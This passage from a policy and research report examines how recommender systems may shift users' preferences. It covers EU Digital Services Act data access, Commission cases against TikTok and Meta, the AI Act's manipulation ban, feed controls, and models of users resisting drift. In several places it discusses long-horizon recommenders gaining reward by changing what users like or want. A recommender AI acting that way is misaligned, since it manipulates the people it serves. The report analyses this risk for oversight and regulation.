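- Each recommender can train only on data from its own group. This gives both of them less data, which may harm one more than the other. Making the groups equal in size helps, with everyone else left out of the comparison.
- The platform can assign whole clusters of similar users to the same recommender. Less information then crosses between the groups, but only if the clusters capture who influences whose recommendations.
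- The platform can divide the videos as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own half. Both recommenders then have less to choose from.

Training on separate data is probably the best choice for this experiment, because the long-horizon and myopic recommenders must not learn from each other's users. If both do worse with less data, the platform can give each more users.

Creators can also cause spillover. If flamenco does well with the long-horizon group, creators may make more of it, and the myopic group will see the new videos too. Dividing the videos between the groups or keeping the experiment small would limit this. Kalra's treatment covered only 1% of the platform's users, so creators had little reason to change what they made. But a small test, like the experiments on X and Facebook, would miss any further effect on users if creators adapted to a platform-wide change.

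## The EU Digital Services Act, data access and user controls

Outside researchers cannot set up test slates or restore users' profiles, and platforms have little reason to run such experiments themselves. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) could help with both problems by making large platforms assess the risks their recommenders create and letting researchers request internal data.

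### What platforms must do

The strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services and enforces the rules (Peers, 2026). It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta, X, Google and TikTok run designated services, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026.

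Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence those parameters. A platform could comply by saying that watch time counts heavily, without saying whether it trains the recommender to maximize watch time on the next video or over a month. Users would then not know whether the recommender has an incentive to change their preferences.

Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing, according to the law firm Freshfields. They could therefore ask what reward the system is trained to maximise and over what time horizon, which is enough to tell whether it could have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences.

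Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Preference shifts are not on the list. A shift toward betting clips could still qualify because of the harm it does, but a shift toward flamenco probably could not. The Act therefore judges influence mainly by harm, and a platform can breach it without intending to influence anyone.

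Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines say that platforms should not nudge people towards the profiled feed, and should stop collecting data to profile them while they use the non-profiled one.

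### How researchers can apply for data

Article 40 gives researchers access to two kinds of data. They can get data that is already public, such as posts, directly from the platform. For internal data, they have to go through a regulator, under a procedure set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025):

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge how well platforms reduce them.
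2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The platform has 15 days to object. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.
4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. If the platform still disagrees, it can propose mediation, which the regulator may decline. Mediation can last up to 40 working days once it begins.

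If every step takes the maximum time allowed, including the 25 working days for requesting and arranging mediation, the process lasts about eight months. Commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work on a secure system.

The regulation's examples of available data include what each user saw and how they responded, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Outside researchers, such as Rystrøm in his study of Amazon, have lacked these records.

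The procedure opened on 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most requests. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, published after the regulator issued guidance in February 2026, the regulator had not yet sent any platform a request and had reportedly rejected one application. No later count appears to be public, so it is unclear whether any researcher has obtained internal data this way.

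Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. It also describes a Berlin court's February 2026 order that X give one research group free access to public data. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country. But public posts do not show what appeared in each person's feed, so the ruling does little for the study of preference shifts.

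### Cases about addictive feeds

The Commission has brought several cases under the Act that concern data access or the design of feeds.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | X | Researchers' access to public data, among other breaches | Fine of €120 million |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications | Preliminary finding |
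| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Told to change the design |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | The For You recommender | Preliminary finding |

In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out why it believes a company has broken the law, and the company can then defend itself. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". It also mentions reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

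The November case is the most relevant here because it concerns the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the problem as a "rabbit hole effect". A Romanian news report, caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, gives more of the reasoning. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the recommender treats this as interest and shows them more. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk, that its efforts to vary people's feeds did too little, and that the recommender prioritises watch time over users' requests to see less of something.

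TikTok rejects these findings too. In Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says users have direct control over what they see.

The Commission describes much the same feedback loop that narrowed users' interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where the recommender had no incentive to change anyone. To win, the Commission has to show that TikTok did too little about a foreseeable risk. It does not have to prove that TikTok's recommender plans ahead or that it changed what people want. This makes the Act easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, but a final decision against TikTok could leave open whether the recommender shifted users' preferences.

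Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would stop the recommender from favouring videos that people watch but regret. A long-horizon recommender would still have an incentive to change users, because it could get more likes by changing what people like. If it were rewarded for matching users' stated wishes, it could also gain by changing those wishes.

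### Would logs be enough?

If researchers obtained all the data the regulation gives as examples, they could fit Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' user model to real recommendation slates and users' choices, then compare its forecasts with A/B test results. They could also look for past tests that compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, like Pinterest's test of RecoMind, and check whether the two groups of users still chose differently after the test ended.

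The logs would still not contain anyone's preferences. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that platform data can show what a system did but not how that affected people. More data would not settle whether the cookery viewer's taste grew stronger or their choices became more consistent, because their clicks fit both explanations.

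Researchers would also depend on the experiments that platforms happened to run. Article 40 covers data that platforms hold, so a platform can object to a request for results that do not exist, and the European Commission's regulation has no procedure for requesting a new experiment.

Article 38 offers a partial way round this. Researchers could recruit volunteers and pay a random half of them to use the profiled feed for several months while the rest used the unprofiled one. Everyone would then use the unprofiled feed, and the researchers would survey both groups and compare what they chose to watch. If the platform followed the EDPB's guidance, it would not update anyone's profile during this stage. The design would then resemble Google's advertising tests, but it would not need the platform's consent.

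This experiment would measure the overall effect of personalised recommendations. It could not separate the effects of long-horizon and myopic training, because volunteers cannot choose how a platform trains its recommender. Volunteers' departures, their past use of the profiled feed and the accounts they newly follow could also distort the comparison, as in earlier experiments.

The Commission could help compare training methods. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices, and those commitments could include testing different planning horizons and surveying users about the results. The platform would then hold the data, and researchers could apply for it under Article 40. None of the cases in the table is known to have led to such a test.

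### Data donation

People can also request their own data from a platform and give it to researchers, a practice called data donation. In a study led by Munmun De Choudhury at Georgia Tech, more than 10,000 British teenagers used their rights under data-protection law to obtain and share their TikTok histories, so the researchers did not need a regulator to approve a request. The News' *Research explores how TikTok’s recommendation system may influence teen beliefs* reports that the team will study what the teenagers watched, including late-night sessions that leave no public trace. The team, which includes Homa Hosseinmardi, the lead author of the YouTube bot study, also plans to use simulations to map how small signals can lead to a rabbit hole.

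Data donation has an advantage over platform logs because researchers can ask the donors questions. They could survey the same teenagers several times to see whether changes in what the feed showed came before changes in what the teenagers said they wanted.

Researchers would still have trouble establishing what caused a change in someone's preferences. Suppose a teenager watches more dieting videos each month and reports growing interest in dieting. The feed may have created that interest, or it may have responded to an interest that came from friends. Simulations can show what a feed would go on to recommend, but not how a person would change in response. Researchers would need to randomly assign data donors to different feeds to find that out.

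The records are also incomplete. Stravato Emes describes TikTok exports that contain only links and times, not the videos, so once a link stops working, researchers cannot tell what the person watched. TikTok's official research tools leave out about a quarter of the videos shown in its For You feed. People who volunteer their histories may also differ from those who do not.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

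Since February 2025, Article 5 of a separate EU law, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour.

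A breach would be hard to prove in the case of the fan of betting clips. A regulator would have to show that the recommender used a manipulative technique and did not simply rank popular videos. It is debatable whether a strategy that software learned by trial and error, unknown to its engineers, is "purposefully" manipulative. The regulator would also have to show that the fan would not have placed the bets with a different feed. A randomised experiment could show that a feed increases betting on average, but not that it caused a particular person's bets. If a taste grows over hundreds of videos, there may be no single decision for the regulator to identify.

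### Telling a feed what to show

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reviews several of these controls. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words, which a language model then interprets. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Instagram lets people adjust topics or reset their recommendations. After a reset, it starts learning from their behaviour again. TikTok's topic controls change how often a subject appears without removing it entirely.

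Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. For example, a user might ask for no more betting clips but watch one that still appears. If the platform treats the request as one signal among many, enough viewing could eventually outweigh it.

The example of A and B shows how a request to see less of something can fail for the users who most need it. Suppose the platform ranks items by the probability of a click and subtracts 0.15 from anything the user has asked not to see. Someone who has never watched betting clips, and so hardly needs the request, has a 0.4 chance of clicking on one, so the clip scores 0.25 and ranks below content A, which scores 0.5. Someone with an established taste who is trying to stop has a 0.7 chance, so the clip scores 0.55 and ranks above A despite the request.

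Trattner proposes that an explicit block or pause should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder request to see less of something could adapt to the user's behaviour. This division is sensible because ignoring a block does more harm to someone fighting a habit than keeping it does to someone whose tastes have changed. Someone who blocked flamenco may hear some at a friend's house and start to enjoy it, but they can then remove the block themselves with little effort.

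He also suggests testing whether blocked topics return early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. Outsiders could run these tests with bots or volunteers. The tests are much easier to run than measurements of preference shifts, because the researcher knows exactly what the user asked for.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain what users can change and, where they offer several ways of ordering a feed, to make the choice easy to reach. It does not require them to obey such requests. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary. Controls also do not help people who never open the settings.

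### Steering a feed by refusing to click

People can influence a feed without any controls by ignoring what they do not want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) uses a mathematical model to calculate how far ahead people must think for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. They decide deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue, and the platform wants them to listen for as long as possible.

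Write r(b) for the value of calm music to the user and r(a) for the lower value of the singer. If other listeners' habits lead the platform to offer the singer by default, refusing is worthwhile only if the user plans ahead for more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions. With invented values of 1 and 0.8, the user gives up 0.8 now to gain 0.2 each time afterwards, so they must look at least five interactions ahead. If the singer were worth 0.95, the figure would be 20. A user who thinks less far ahead keeps accepting the singer, and the platform has no reason to offer anything else.

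A small button for showing disinterest reduces the burden. Let c be the cost of pressing it, and k the time calm music holds the user's attention divided by the time the singer does. The user must now look ahead more than

(r(b) − k·r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions. If the singer holds attention twice as long (k = 0.5) and pressing the button costs 0.05, the requirement falls from 5 to 3.25. The user can press the button and still play the singer almost half the time, so sending the message costs less enjoyment.

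The button works in this model because users who press it also play the singer less often, which makes the singer less profitable to recommend. An engagement-maximising platform has no such reason to respond to someone who presses it but keeps watching, as in the TikTok case. Shirali also assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. His model therefore covers how to get a feed to serve existing preferences, but not how to protect those preferences from change.

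Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study that second problem in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025). They represent a user's opinion as a number from −1 to 1. After each recommendation that the user clicks on, the new opinion is

α·(original opinion) + β·(current opinion) + (1 − α − β)·(recommended opinion)

where α and β set how strongly the user holds on to earlier views. If the user does not click, the recommendation has no effect, and the original opinion gradually pulls them back.

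In an example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a user's opinion starts at −1 and the platform always recommends the opposite extreme, 1. If the user clicks every time, their opinion settles at 0.25, mildly in favour of what they once strongly opposed. If they then stop clicking, it moves to −0.5, −0.8 and −0.92 over the next three steps. A user can therefore limit the drift by clicking less whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started.

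This requires people to remember their original opinion and notice how far they have moved from it, which is hard when the change is slow. The quick recovery also comes from the assumption that original opinions keep pulling people back, so the model cannot show what happens to tastes that last. The model also counts any movement as a loss, so by its measure the new flamenco fan would be better off if they stopped listening.

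A later version, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds the influence of friends. The user now cuts their chance of clicking each time their opinion moves beyond a set tolerance. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions stay far enough from the user's original view, that chance falls towards zero, so protecting the opinion means giving up the recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that this can still be the better choice for someone who cares enough about keeping their opinion. However, the platform can still influence that person through friends who keep clicking.
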